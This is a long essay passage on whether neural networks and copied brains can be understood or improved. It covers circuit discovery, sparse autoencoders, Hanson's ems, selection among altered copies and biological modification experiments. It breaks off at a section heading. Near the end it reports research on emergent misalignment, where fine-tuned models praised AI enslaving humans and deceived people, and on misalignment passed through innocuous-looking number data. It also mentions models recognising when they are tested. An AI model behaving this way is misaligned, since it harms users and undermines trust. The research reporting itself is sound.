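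Lindsey and colleagues describe their method as a stepping stone and call their results a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two. But they also say that their most consistent finding was the models' "massive complexity", and that a faithful description of a model's mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

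### A possible workspace in Claude

A result Anthropic published in July 2026 could make part of the problem smaller. People are aware of only a fraction of what their brains do. They can describe a plan for dinner, but not how they recognise a face. Cognitive scientists have proposed that the brain shares some information through a "global workspace", which makes it available for speech and deliberate reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have something similar, made up of the internal representations that a model can put into words.

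According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an openly available model, Gurnee and colleagues found these representations with a new tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a small change in each of a system's variables would change each of its outputs. The article adds that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Anthropic also invited outside comments, including from two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) responded with *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

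If Gurnee and colleagues are right, researchers might be able to follow much of a model's deliberate reasoning without first explaining everything else it does, which would help them check what the model is doing. Following that reasoning would not explain the automatic processing outside the workspace, just as a person's description of their plans doesn't explain how they see.

### Several explanations for one network

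Even with a perfect method for reading a network, researchers might find more than one explanation that fits. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the two main ways of finding explanations. One is to look for a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour and then interpret that part. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for activity that matches it. In the same network, different parts could reproduce the behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the usual tests of cause and effect.

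The same unit can be described as computing two different logical functions, depending on what its signals represent. Suppose its output is high when both of its inputs are high, and low otherwise. If "high" means true, the unit computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If "low" means true, it computes OR, because its output is true whenever at least one input is true. Recording the unit more accurately wouldn't show which description is right. That depends on how the rest of the network uses the signal, which might also be ambiguous in some networks.

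Modellers of the fly could choose between explanations by measuring one more neuron, because the connectome was missing information. Méloux and colleagues faced a different difficulty, since they already had access to everything in their networks.

One response is to accept several explanations as long as each lets people predict or control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues mention this option and a stricter one, which requires an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes comparing explanations by their explanatory virtues, such as simplicity. Competing explanations may also disagree less than they seem to when they describe the same process at different levels, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues the Clock and the Pizza do.

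These replies work well for someone who wants to use a network, but are less satisfying for someone who wants to know what a brain is computing. Two explanations could both predict the brain's ordinary behaviour but predict different effects from an untested change.

### The cost of searching for circuits

Finding an explanation can also take too much computing time. The most direct way to find the smallest part of a network that produces a behaviour is to test every possible combination of components. A network with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests per second, testing them all would take about 40 trillion years.

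A cleverer search might avoid most of this work. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether one exists for simple layered networks. They proved that many versions of the search problem are intractable, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Many remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. A perfect copy of a brain would not remove this obstacle, because the search would be difficult even with complete data.

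However, such proofs concern the hardest cases, and real networks may be easier. Researchers also don't always need the smallest circuit, and Adolfi and colleagues show that some more modest questions are tractable and still useful. Nanda's team noticed a pattern in the addition network, formed a hypothesis and checked it, without testing every combination of neurons.

Newer methods are meant to make the search practical. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) infers a circuit from a model's activity, without the interventions that earlier methods relied on. The work required grows roughly with the square of the number of places examined in the model, so doubling that number takes about four times the work. In the exhaustive search, adding a single component would double the work. A circuit inferred this way still needs testing, since connections inferred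 from recordings of the microprocessor were sometimes wrong. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead offers provable guarantees about the circuits it finds, but a circuit guaranteed to be correct may still be too large for a person to understand.

### Google DeepMind's change of aims

Nanda now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2025 the team gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering large models, partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders, like the networks behind Anthropic's attribution graphs, represent a model's activity using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many researchers hoped that these features would correspond to the concepts a model uses.

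In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, a much simpler tool that calculates a weighted sum of a model's activity, using weights learned from labelled examples. The team decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

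Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing sparse autoencoders with scarce data, unbalanced data and mislabelled examples. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed good at revealing misleading patterns in the data, but simple methods did about as well. Kantamneni and colleagues noted that sparse autoencoders might still be useful for other tasks.

These tests measured whether the features were useful, not whether they were real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested the second question by generating artificial data from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A set of features can therefore reproduce a system's activity fairly well even if most of them are wrong. This is a reason for caution about any method that judges its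 features by how well they reproduce a model, though Anthropic also checks its graphs by intervening in the model.

By September 2025 Nanda had come to doubt the whole project. Robert Wiblin, who published an interview with him that month, summarised his view as that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Around the start of December the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announcing a move towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on tasks that stand in for them. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which simply steering the model's activity had worked better than more complex methods.

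*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this change, arguing that judging interpretability by its results on practical tasks favours whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a fair point about what the tests measure. A probe can detect harmful requests without explaining how the model recognises them, so its success isn't evidence that it provides a better explanation. Lindsey and colleagues also argue that simple tools are best at testing an idea somebody already has, and that coming up with the right idea will often be harder. Their graphs led them to mechanisms they say they would not have guessed.

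The dispute is partly about priorities, since a team can stop looking for complete explanations because other work is more urgent. But Wiblin also reported that Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Many researchers are still interested in the underlying problems, which a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and other organisations collected in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

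### Small networks and large ones

The addition network fits both predictions about systems that are fully open to inspection. Researchers were able to explain it, which is the expected result if lack of access is the main obstacle, and its task is narrow and regular, like those Lillicrap and Kording expected people to be able to explain. A weighted sum of five cosines gave better answers than the network did. For large language models, the evidence so far better fits Lillicrap and Kording's prediction that any explanation short enough to understand would perform much worse than the network. Even 10 million features, far too many for anyone to hold in mind, matched an 18-layer language model on only half of the test prompts. With full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers have produced good explanations of particular answers, such as the capital of Texas, but nobody has combined them into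 an account from which a programmer could write an equally capable model.

Such an account may still exist. Some of the failures are due to known gaps in the tools, such as their inability to explain attention, and researchers have had only a few years to fill them. It is also still an open question whether people can understand a model's general methods without summarising all the facts it has learned. Claude's two-step route to "Austin" is a small piece of evidence that they can.

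It is also unclear how large a network has to be before it becomes difficult to explain. The breadth of the task is probably not the only factor. Zhong and colleagues' networks all did the same simple sums, but those with two to four layers were much less likely than one-layer networks to arrange the numbers in the circles that researchers knew how to interpret.

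## The arguments over improving a copy without understanding it

A copied brain might be as hard to explain as a large language model. Its owners could still try to improve it by running it faster, training it, changing its settings or redesigning its structure. Most of the disagreement is about the last two.

### Faster copies, and more of them

If people learn to copy a brain, we can expect them to run many copies, or to run one faster on better hardware. Hanson bases most of his forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016) on this. He calls brain emulations "ems" and expects the typical working em to run about 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Ems would also copy themselves at the start of a working day, and each copy would end or retire when the day was over. Hanson thinks such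 an economy might double every few weeks.

Hanson forecasts rapid economic growth mainly because workers could be copied, so factories could produce them as quickly as they produce machines. He calls it a myth that faster workers would by themselves make the economy grow much faster.

Neither change makes an em more intelligent. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes speed from intelligence, so a mind that is only faster doesn't count as more intelligent. But he also describes how each gain in speed might make the next come sooner. Suppose that designers as able as humans need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that they run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years however many doublings follow. Chalmers notes that physical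 limits would stop the series. The calculation also leaves out work such as building chip factories, which wouldn't go faster just because the designers think faster.

### Training and the ageing of copies

Hanson also relies on training. He expects employers to want little variation in productivity among their workers but a lot among their trainees. An employer who trains a hundred copies and duplicates only the best gains from an exceptional success and loses little from the failures. Employers would be just as selective about whom to scan, and Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people.

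Training is limited because brains become less flexible as they adapt to particular circumstances. Hanson expects ems to fall behind younger ems within a few centuries of their own experience and then retire. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience three centuries in less than four months. The employer could retrain a saved copy of the young em, but it would start with the same capacity to learn as before.

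Hanson bases this partly on software, which becomes harder to change as programmers keep adding to it. In the podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he explained why he thinks large programs inevitably "rot" this way. It is less clear how far the comparison applies to brains. Old people's brains have also aged physically, so nobody knows how much of their inflexibility comes from experience alone. A copy wouldn't have to reproduce the physical aging.

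### A limited set of tweaks

Hanson expects few improvements to ems beyond speeding them up, copying them and training them. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, he writes that ems "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks", because people will still understand brains poorly. He still allows for many tweaks, since one of his wage forecasts assumes that 1,000 useful ones are available. He had held a similar view since 1994, when he pointed out that even evolution had mostly left the brain's old, complex systems alone and added new functions by wrapping new modules around them.

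Hanson (2016) explained his reasons at more length in a mailing list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*. He asked readers to imagine receiving dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago that do similar jobs. They come only as object code, the machine instructions without the names and comments that programmers write. Anyone could run these programs, but it would be very hard to extract from them a clean, general program that did the same work. Hanson thinks that extracting a generic brain from particular human brains would be hard for the same reason. This fits his earlier comparison of copying a brain to porting software, since changing what a tangled program does is much harder than moving it to a new machine.

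Rafal Smigrodzki, who took the other side in the exchange, thought the comparison misleading. He argued that:

- whole scientific disciplines describe the brain, and would know far more by the time anyone could make an em;
- the brain organises itself from a small number of principles, so a builder would need to know only those;
- the brain is modular, since a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb.

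He expected an em to be able to keep its most important memories and attitudes and clear out the rest.

Hanson replied that programs that learn from data would be just as hard to reconstruct from their object code. He wrote that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary software, or whether a few principles would work without a lot of other detail. He also thought the electrodes proved little. They are weak evidence, because the software that turns brain signals into movement has to learn how to use those signals. The digital sphinx showed how much a learned decoder can achieve with almost any signals.

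Smigrodzki's argument about principles is better, and it resembles what Byrnes, and Lillicrap and Kording, say about the genome. But someone who knows the principles by which a brain organises itself already understands much of it. So Smigrodzki and Hanson agree that reorganising a brain requires understanding, but disagree about how much people will understand.

Another early exchange, about how quickly different kinds of mind could be enhanced, suggests a way around the problem. In *Upgrading*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, agreed that a system without internal simplicity would improve more slowly, and added that documentation matters too, especially of the interfaces between modules. If the interfaces are well documented, engineers can design new modules without understanding the old ones. Brains have neither the simplicity nor the documentation, but Koene's plan to record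 the signals that cross the boundary of each piece of tissue might supply some of that documentation. If it did, add-on modules of the kind Hanson described in 1994 would be easier to build than changes to the tissue itself.

### Trial and selection

Someone who doesn't know which changes would help can try many and keep the best. Evolution produced the human brain in much the same way, but an experimenter with a copy would have advantages over evolution. A hundred altered copies could take the same test at the same time. A failed change would do no lasting damage, because the experimenter could return to the saved original. The experimenter could also start the next round as soon as the test ended, whereas each new human generation takes more than twenty years.

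Supporters of this approach also point out that brains survive large injuries. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and many of these children can walk and talk afterwards. If a brain can cope with losing half its cortex, a slight change to one type of synapse is unlikely to ruin it.

But surviving an injury shows only that a change can be harmless, or nearly so, and selection requires changes that help. The mechanisms that protect a brain from harmful changes could also weaken the effect of helpful ones. In the crab circuits that Prinz and colleagues modelled, most synapses could vary enormously with little effect on the rhythm, and selection can't favor one circuit over another when they behave identically.

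A made-up example shows when the method works. Suppose that each random change alters a copy's test score by an amount drawn from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The typical change does harm, but about 16% of changes help. If the experimenter tests n altered copies, the best one changes the score on average by

mean + standard deviation × e(n),

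where e(n) is the average of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 100 copies e(n) is about 2.5, so the best copy gains about 1.5 points.

| Altered copies tested | e(n) | Average effect of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | +0.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +2.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | +2.9 |

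Each extra copy tested in the same round adds less, so it is better to work in several rounds and start each one from the previous winner. If the odds stayed the same, ten rounds of 100 copies would gain about 15 points, compared with 2.2 for one round of 1,000. In practice the odds would probably get worse, because the easiest improvements would run out and some changes would interfere with earlier ones.

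The result also depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With a mean of −4 instead of −1, only about one change in 32,000 would help, and a batch of 100 copies would have a 0.3% chance of containing an improvement. Nobody has measured these values for any brain, and they would depend on what the experimenter varied. Flipping random bits in the stored program would probably do much more harm than strengthening a whole class of synapses by a few percent, so knowledge of the parts could improve the odds even without a theory of how the brain works.

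For now, testing copies would also take a lot of time and hardware. If a copy were as slow and as large as the basic human-scale model that Schons mentions, a test that lasted one day for the copy would take four months in real time, and testing 100 copies at once would need 1.4 million graphics processors. Even evolving Thompson's circuit to do one simple task took about 205,000 trials.

### When the test misses a harm

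Selection improves whatever the test measures, but anything else can get worse. Suppose each change in the example also affects something the test doesn't measure, such as how well the copy remembers events after a month. This second effect also has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and is unrelated to the first. The best of 100 copies still appears to gain 1.5 points, but on average it loses one point elsewhere, for a real gain of 0.5. In about a third of searches, the selected copy would be worse overall than the original.

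Testing more copies still helps in that case, because a higher score doesn't make the hidden loss any larger. It stops helping if the gain itself causes the harm. Suppose every point gained on the test causes a loss of two points elsewhere. The best of 100 copies then gains 1.5 and loses 3, so it ends up 1.5 points worse than the original. The best of 1,000 gains 2.2 and loses 4.5, so it ends up even worse, but the experimenter would see only its higher score.

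Random errors in the test are less serious. If they also have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 copies will appear to have gained about 2.5 points when it has really gained 0.8, because random error probably raised its score. The experimenter can correct this by testing the leading copies again, but repeating the test won't reveal harms it wasn't designed to detect.

Tests can miss such harms because some differences in a nervous system appear only under particular conditions or after a delay. Oxytocin neurons behave much as normal outside suckling, taste aversion can depend on events hours earlier, and crabs with similar rhythms in ordinary seawater respond differently to extreme acidity. A copied lawyer might draft contracts faster after a change but become reckless or depressed several months later. Longer and more varied tests would catch more of these problems, but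 they would slow the search. The experimenter would also have to know what to look for, which requires some of the understanding that selection was meant to replace.

### Why evolution has not already made the change

Bostrom and Sandberg discuss a similar problem in medicine in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008). They define an enhancement as something that improves a part of the human organism beyond its normal healthy state or adds a new capacity. In their "evolutionary optimality challenge," they ask of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If a change looks beneficial and evolution could easily have made it, it may have a hidden drawback.

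They compare evolution to a great engineer because the comparison helps identify how evolution differs from one. They think a proposal can meet the challenge in three ways.

**Changed tradeoffs.** Evolution may have produced tradeoffs suited to conditions that no longer exist. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could have been a disadvantage even if it improved thinking. Many people now have more than enough food, so they might benefit from a change that evolution would have selected against.

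**Value discordance.** Evolution favours reproduction, while people want other things as well. Contraception, for example, works against reproduction, but many people are glad to have it. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this kind of change to the work of a mediocre technician who couldn't design a car but could turn a BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. The technician succeeds because the new goal is different and much easier.

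**Evolutionary restrictions.** People have tools and materials that evolution lacked. No animal has evolved a radio, but an engineer could connect a copied brain to a calculator or a distant library. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what people still can't do with modern technology.

These exceptions look promising for a copied brain. It doesn't need food or have to fit through a birth canal, and its owner may value traits that evolution did not select for. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, suggests that fairly small changes to the brain might greatly improve mathematical ability and literacy, because evolution has had little time to select for either. Such changes might leave less of the cortex for smell or navigation, which might be acceptable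 to an accountant who worked only in virtual reality.

But a change that meets the challenge may still bring only a small benefit. Enlarging the brain is an obvious candidate. Bostrom and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans, and the earlier paper reported 0.33. Size would then account for only 11% to 16% of the variation between people, even if the correlation is entirely due to size itself. Someone enlarging a copy would also have to decide where to put the new neurons and how to connect them.

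Sleep is a harder case. The owner of a copied worker might want to remove the need for it, and saving energy would no longer be a reason to keep it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so a drug that reduces it doesn't clearly meet the challenge. They compare this to the writer G. K. Chesterton's rule that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why someone put it there. The owner of a copy could restore an earlier state if the sleepless version deteriorated, but would have to notice the deterioration first.

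Answering the challenge means explaining why a trait exists, which belongs to the top of Marr's three levels. Someone can know that scarce food limited the brain's energy supply without knowing how the brain computes anything. So improving a copy with changes of this kind may require knowing what evolution was trading off, but not how the brain works. The challenge is also a reason to expect most random changes to do harm, as in the made-up example, at least to abilities that evolution has acted on for a long time.

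### Whether emulation is an extendible method

Chalmers asks whether the method that produced a mind can also produce a better one. He calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to create more intelligent systems. He argues that machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers who had used it to create human-level intelligence could soon improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children.

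Chalmers also puts brain emulation among the methods that are not obviously extendible. Making an emulation more accurate brings it closer to the original brain, but doesn't make it more intelligent than that brain. In most engineering, by contrast, the methods that produced the first version usually help to produce a better second one.

Chalmers still expects emulation to help indirectly. Emulated researchers running on fast computers might develop other kinds of AI sooner than people could. Experimenters might modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent, or use emulations to learn how thinking works and then build something better. In each case, he says, another method must supplement emulation. Selection among altered copies could be that method, since he counts artificial evolution as extendible. But the improvement would then come from evolution, with the copy only as its starting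 point.

A possible objection is that human brains are at a local maximum, where every small change makes them worse and a better design would have to be very different. Chalmers finds this implausible but can't rule it out. If it were true, trial and selection with small changes would fail however many copies the experimenter tested, and improving the brain would require redesigning it.

If copies can't be extended, they may lose out to software that can. Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* lists reasons people give for expecting this, including that other software would be easier to understand and could modify itself more easily. *The Age of Em* mostly avoids the problem by assuming that when ems arrive, other forms of AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability. That assumption now looks doubtful because AI has advanced so much since the book was published in 2016. If more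 easily improved AI comes first, there may be little demand for improved copies, even if someone could make them.

### A copy that nobody can modify

The inability to improve a copy could also make it safer. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes imagines a program that perfectly simulates one very intelligent and kind adult. Nobody can interpret the program, and changing random bits mostly breaks it. People could run many fast copies of this person and have them take their time working out how to build advanced AI safely.

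A copy made by reverse-engineering could do the same work, but the people who understood it could also redesign it. Byrnes suggests they might train a new one with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, or replace its innate drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price. A careful team could choose not to do this, but if it published its methods, other people would try. He doubts anyone could keep such methods secret for long. He therefore wishes copying without understanding were possible, but he believes it isn't.

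The argument depends on random changes nearly always breaking the copy. If the odds were closer to those in the first made-up example, someone could modify the copy by trial and selection without learning to read it. That might be more dangerous than a redesign based on understanding. A company that scored altered copies by their effect on its share price could end up with something like the single-minded worker that Byrnes fears, and would know less about what else had changed.

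A population of copies can also change even if nobody can alter any of them. Hanson gave the example of a contract lawyer who is willing to have copies made as long as each can earn enough to find life worth living. She keeps agreeing to copies until wages fall to her minimum. Lawyers who want more than that lose their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of her. If this happened in many professions, it would favour people who are unusually willing to be copied and to live on little. This would be natural selection acting on values, and it would require no understanding of brains.

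Theft is another risk that unreadable code doesn't prevent, because thieves could run the program without understanding it. Hanson warned that thieves who got hold of one copy of a person could duplicate it millions of times and torture the duplicates to force them to work.

### Partial results on the way to a copy

Some people who worry about AI object to brain emulation research because they think it could speed up the development of dangerous AI long before it delivered a trustworthy copied person. Before researchers had a complete working copy, they would probably develop accurate models of single neurons, rules for how synapses learn and working models of pieces of cortex. AI developers could use any of these without caring whether the result resembled a human being.

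Copying without understanding would avoid some of this, because a project that never worked out the brain's learning algorithms couldn't leak them. But the project would still need methods for copying tissue, and anyone who could copy a whole brain could copy part of one first. It would also need accurate models of how synapses change, because a copy without them couldn't form new long-term memories.

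One reply is that AI developers have made rapid progress without detailed knowledge of brains, so partial results from emulation research might add little. Another is that some parts of the research are much less useful to AI developers than others. A connectome, for example, mostly shows how neurons connect, not how those connections change with experience. Byrnes supports mapping a human connectome despite his fears about redesign.

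The first reply would weaken if emulation research started to succeed, because the research would then have more to offer AI developers. The risk would also be greater for projects that use training to fill in whatever they can't measure, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly's visual system. A project that did the same with human cortex might have a network that performed useful tasks long before it could show that the network thought like any particular person.

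## What happened when systems were modified without being understood

Nobody has a copied brain to modify, but people have changed cells, living brains and trained networks without being able to explain how those systems worked. Most of these changes had the intended effect, but it was often much harder to find out whether they also did harm.

### A bacterium with 149 unexplained genes

In 2016 Craig Venter and colleagues made JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium with only 473 genes. They started from a version of *Mycoplasma mycoides* with 901 genes and tried to keep only those it needs to grow in a laboratory. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that 149 of the remaining genes, about 31%, had no known specific function. Biologists couldn't assign 79 of those to even a broad category of function. The builders knew the cell needed nearly all of these genes without knowing what they did.

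According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, the team had first tried to design the cell by choosing genes using databases of what each one does, but the genome they synthesized did not produce a living cell. They then turned to trial and error, inserting pieces of DNA at random into the 901-gene version to disable genes and checking which cells kept growing. The cell could not survive without 240 of its genes and could easily do without 432. Losing any of the other 229 slowed its growth to some degree.

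*Trimming the genomic fat* adds that the team had to keep at least one gene from certain pairs, because the cell could survive losing either gene but not both. Similarly, a behaviour may survive the loss of either of two brain circuits but not both. The finished cell took about three hours to divide, compared with one hour for its parent.

In *Evolution of a minimal cell*, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023) grew a slightly larger version of the minimal cell, with 493 genes, in competition with its 901-gene parent and found that it was 53% less fit. They then let four populations of it evolve for 300 days, or 2,000 generations, without guiding the mutations. By the end, their average fitness was 0.998, where 1 is the fitness of the original parent.

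This is good evidence that selection can repair a damaged system that nobody fully understands, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Each population had more than 10 million cells, enough for every letter of the genome to mutate more than 250 times during the experiment. Growth was the only goal, and selection acted on every cell continuously. Someone modifying a copied brain might be able to test only a few hundred versions. The experiment also measured fitness in a single growth medium, and a cell that does well there could do badly elsewhere.

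The same mutation could also help one kind of cell more than the other. Both kinds often acquired mutations that cut short a gene called *ftsZ*, which helps control cell division. When Moger-Reischer and colleagues put one such mutation into unevolved cells, it raised fitness by 25% in the parent but only 14% in the minimal cell. If brains are similar in this way, a change that greatly helps one copied person might help another much less.

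Biologists have since explained some of the mysterious genes. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides, encodes an assortment* puts the unexplained share at about 15% and predicts molecular functions for about a quarter of those genes. The cell regained its fitness without anyone using these findings.

### Mice that learned better

In brains, the best-known change of a single setting involves the NMDA receptor, a protein at many synapses. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* explains that the receptor opens only when the sending neuron releases glutamate while the receiving neuron is already active. This lets it detect when the two events coincide, which makes it useful for learning. Young animals have more receptors with a subunit called NR2B, which keeps the receptor open longer.

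Tang and colleagues (1999) bred mice with extra NR2B in the forebrain. Compared with ordinary mice, they recognised familiar objects after longer delays, formed stronger memories of frightening events and learned sooner to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. Wang, Cui and colleagues found similar memory gains in rats (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, 2009), and Cui, Jin and colleagues found better working memory in mice with extra NR2B (*Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation and Enhancing Working*, 2011).

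Tang's team had a theory of what the receptor does at a synapse and a reason to expect that more NR2B would help. They didn't know how the forebrain stores a memory of a pool, but they didn't need to. They used what they knew about the receptor to choose what to change, and a few behavioural tests to confirm that the change had worked.

A drawback appeared when researchers tested the mice's responses to pain. *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain* reports that the modified mice responded like ordinary mice to brief pain, but more strongly after inflammation. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* reports that after an injection of formalin, an irritant, they responded more strongly only in the last phase of the response. It also reports that they were more sensitive to touch one and three days after an injection that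 causes lasting inflammation.

The stronger response might partly reflect better learning about an injury rather than more intense pain. But other evidence links NR2B to lasting pain itself. According to *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain*, inflammation raises NR2B levels in part of the cortex of unmodified animals, and drugs that block NR2B reduce their sensitivity.

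Tests of learning or ordinary pain would not have revealed this drawback, because it appears only in injured animals. The evolutionary optimality challenge leads people to look for hidden drawbacks like this one, though nobody has shown that adult mice have less NR2B to avoid it.

### Stimulating brains and driving chosen neurons

Doctors have used deep brain stimulation for decades to change the activity of human brains, without a settled explanation of why it helps. A surgeon places electrodes in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin. In 1987 Benabid and colleagues reported that rapid pulses to part of the thalamus relieved tremor, and the method later became a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease.

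Surgeons had sometimes destroyed the same tissue, with similar benefits, so many researchers assumed the pulses silenced it. Later recordings suggested that the pulses also excite the fibres leading out of the area. Some researchers think the treatment works mainly by breaking up abnormal rhythms. Researchers still disagree about how much each effect contributes.

Doctors can use deep brain stimulation without knowing how it works because they can observe its effects and adjust it. A tremor often subsides soon after the current comes on. If the patient's speech becomes slurred, the doctor can lower the current or switch to another contact on the electrode. The surgery can cause permanent harm, but most effects of the stimulation fade when the device is off.

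Depression has been harder to treat this way. Its symptoms change slowly and vary a lot on their own, so a doctor can't simply adjust the current until the patient improves. In a trial of 90 patients (Holtzheimer et al., 2017), those who had six months of stimulation did not do significantly better than those whose implanted device stayed off. The trial tested only one target, so other targets or settings might still work, but searching for them is slow because each attempt takes months to judge.

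Vision researchers have achieved finer control by using one unexplained network to control another. In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo studied V4, an area of monkey visual cortex that responds to moderately complex shapes. They worked in four steps:

1. They showed monkeys many images and recorded how strongly the neurons at each electrode in V4 responded.
2. They took an artificial network trained to recognise objects and fitted a formula that predicted each recording site's response from the activity of the network's units.
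3. They started with a random image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise the predicted response of a chosen site.
4. They showed the finished images to the monkeys and recorded the real responses.

Many of the images activated their chosen sites more strongly than any of the natural photographs did. The team had less success designing images to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. They did not need to explain either the monkey's visual cortex or the artificial network to do this, and the many strange textures the procedure produced did not explain V4 either.

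*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes a much larger model, trained on recordings from mice watching natural videos. It also predicted responses to stimuli unlike any in its training, such as moving dots. Experimenters could use such a model to search a vast number of images before showing any to an animal. But both models predict responses to what an animal sees. They would be much less help to someone who wanted to make a lasting change to the brain, because they don't predict what its synapses would do afterwards.

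### Training on insecure code

Trained networks provide the largest body of evidence. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8 on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI models' ability. GPT-6 Astra scores 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model. Developers achieved most of this gain through more computing power, better data and better training methods. They did not rely on detailed explanations of earlier models, since even attribution graphs often fail to explain a model's answers.

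The same methods can produce changes that nobody intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe one that they discovered by accident and first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for programming help, followed by code with a security flaw and no warning about it.

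The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but its behavior also changed outside programming. Its answers to harmless questions sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice or praise for Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were "misaligned", meaning roughly that they were harmful or expressed harmful aims, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the same training, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

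Betley and colleagues ran several controls to find out what had caused it:

- Models trained on secure code, in otherwise similar examples, did not become broadly misaligned.
- Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests did what users asked, but did not show the same range of malicious behaviour.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not change in this way if the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security.

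The last control is the most informative because the code was identical and the examples differed only in whether the assistant seemed to be deceiving someone. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

Other researchers have reproduced the result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found increases on all six of its tests, the largest being 23.1 percentage points for deception. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code in four families of models and found that alignment fell after the insecure training in all four.

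Emergent misalignment also has causes other than insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. Subtly bad advice caused slightly more of it than obviously bad advice. They also produced it with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

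Training examples can be harmful without looking harmful. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences, which would have looked ordinary to a developer reading them, could still make it misaligned.

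### Looking for the cause inside the network

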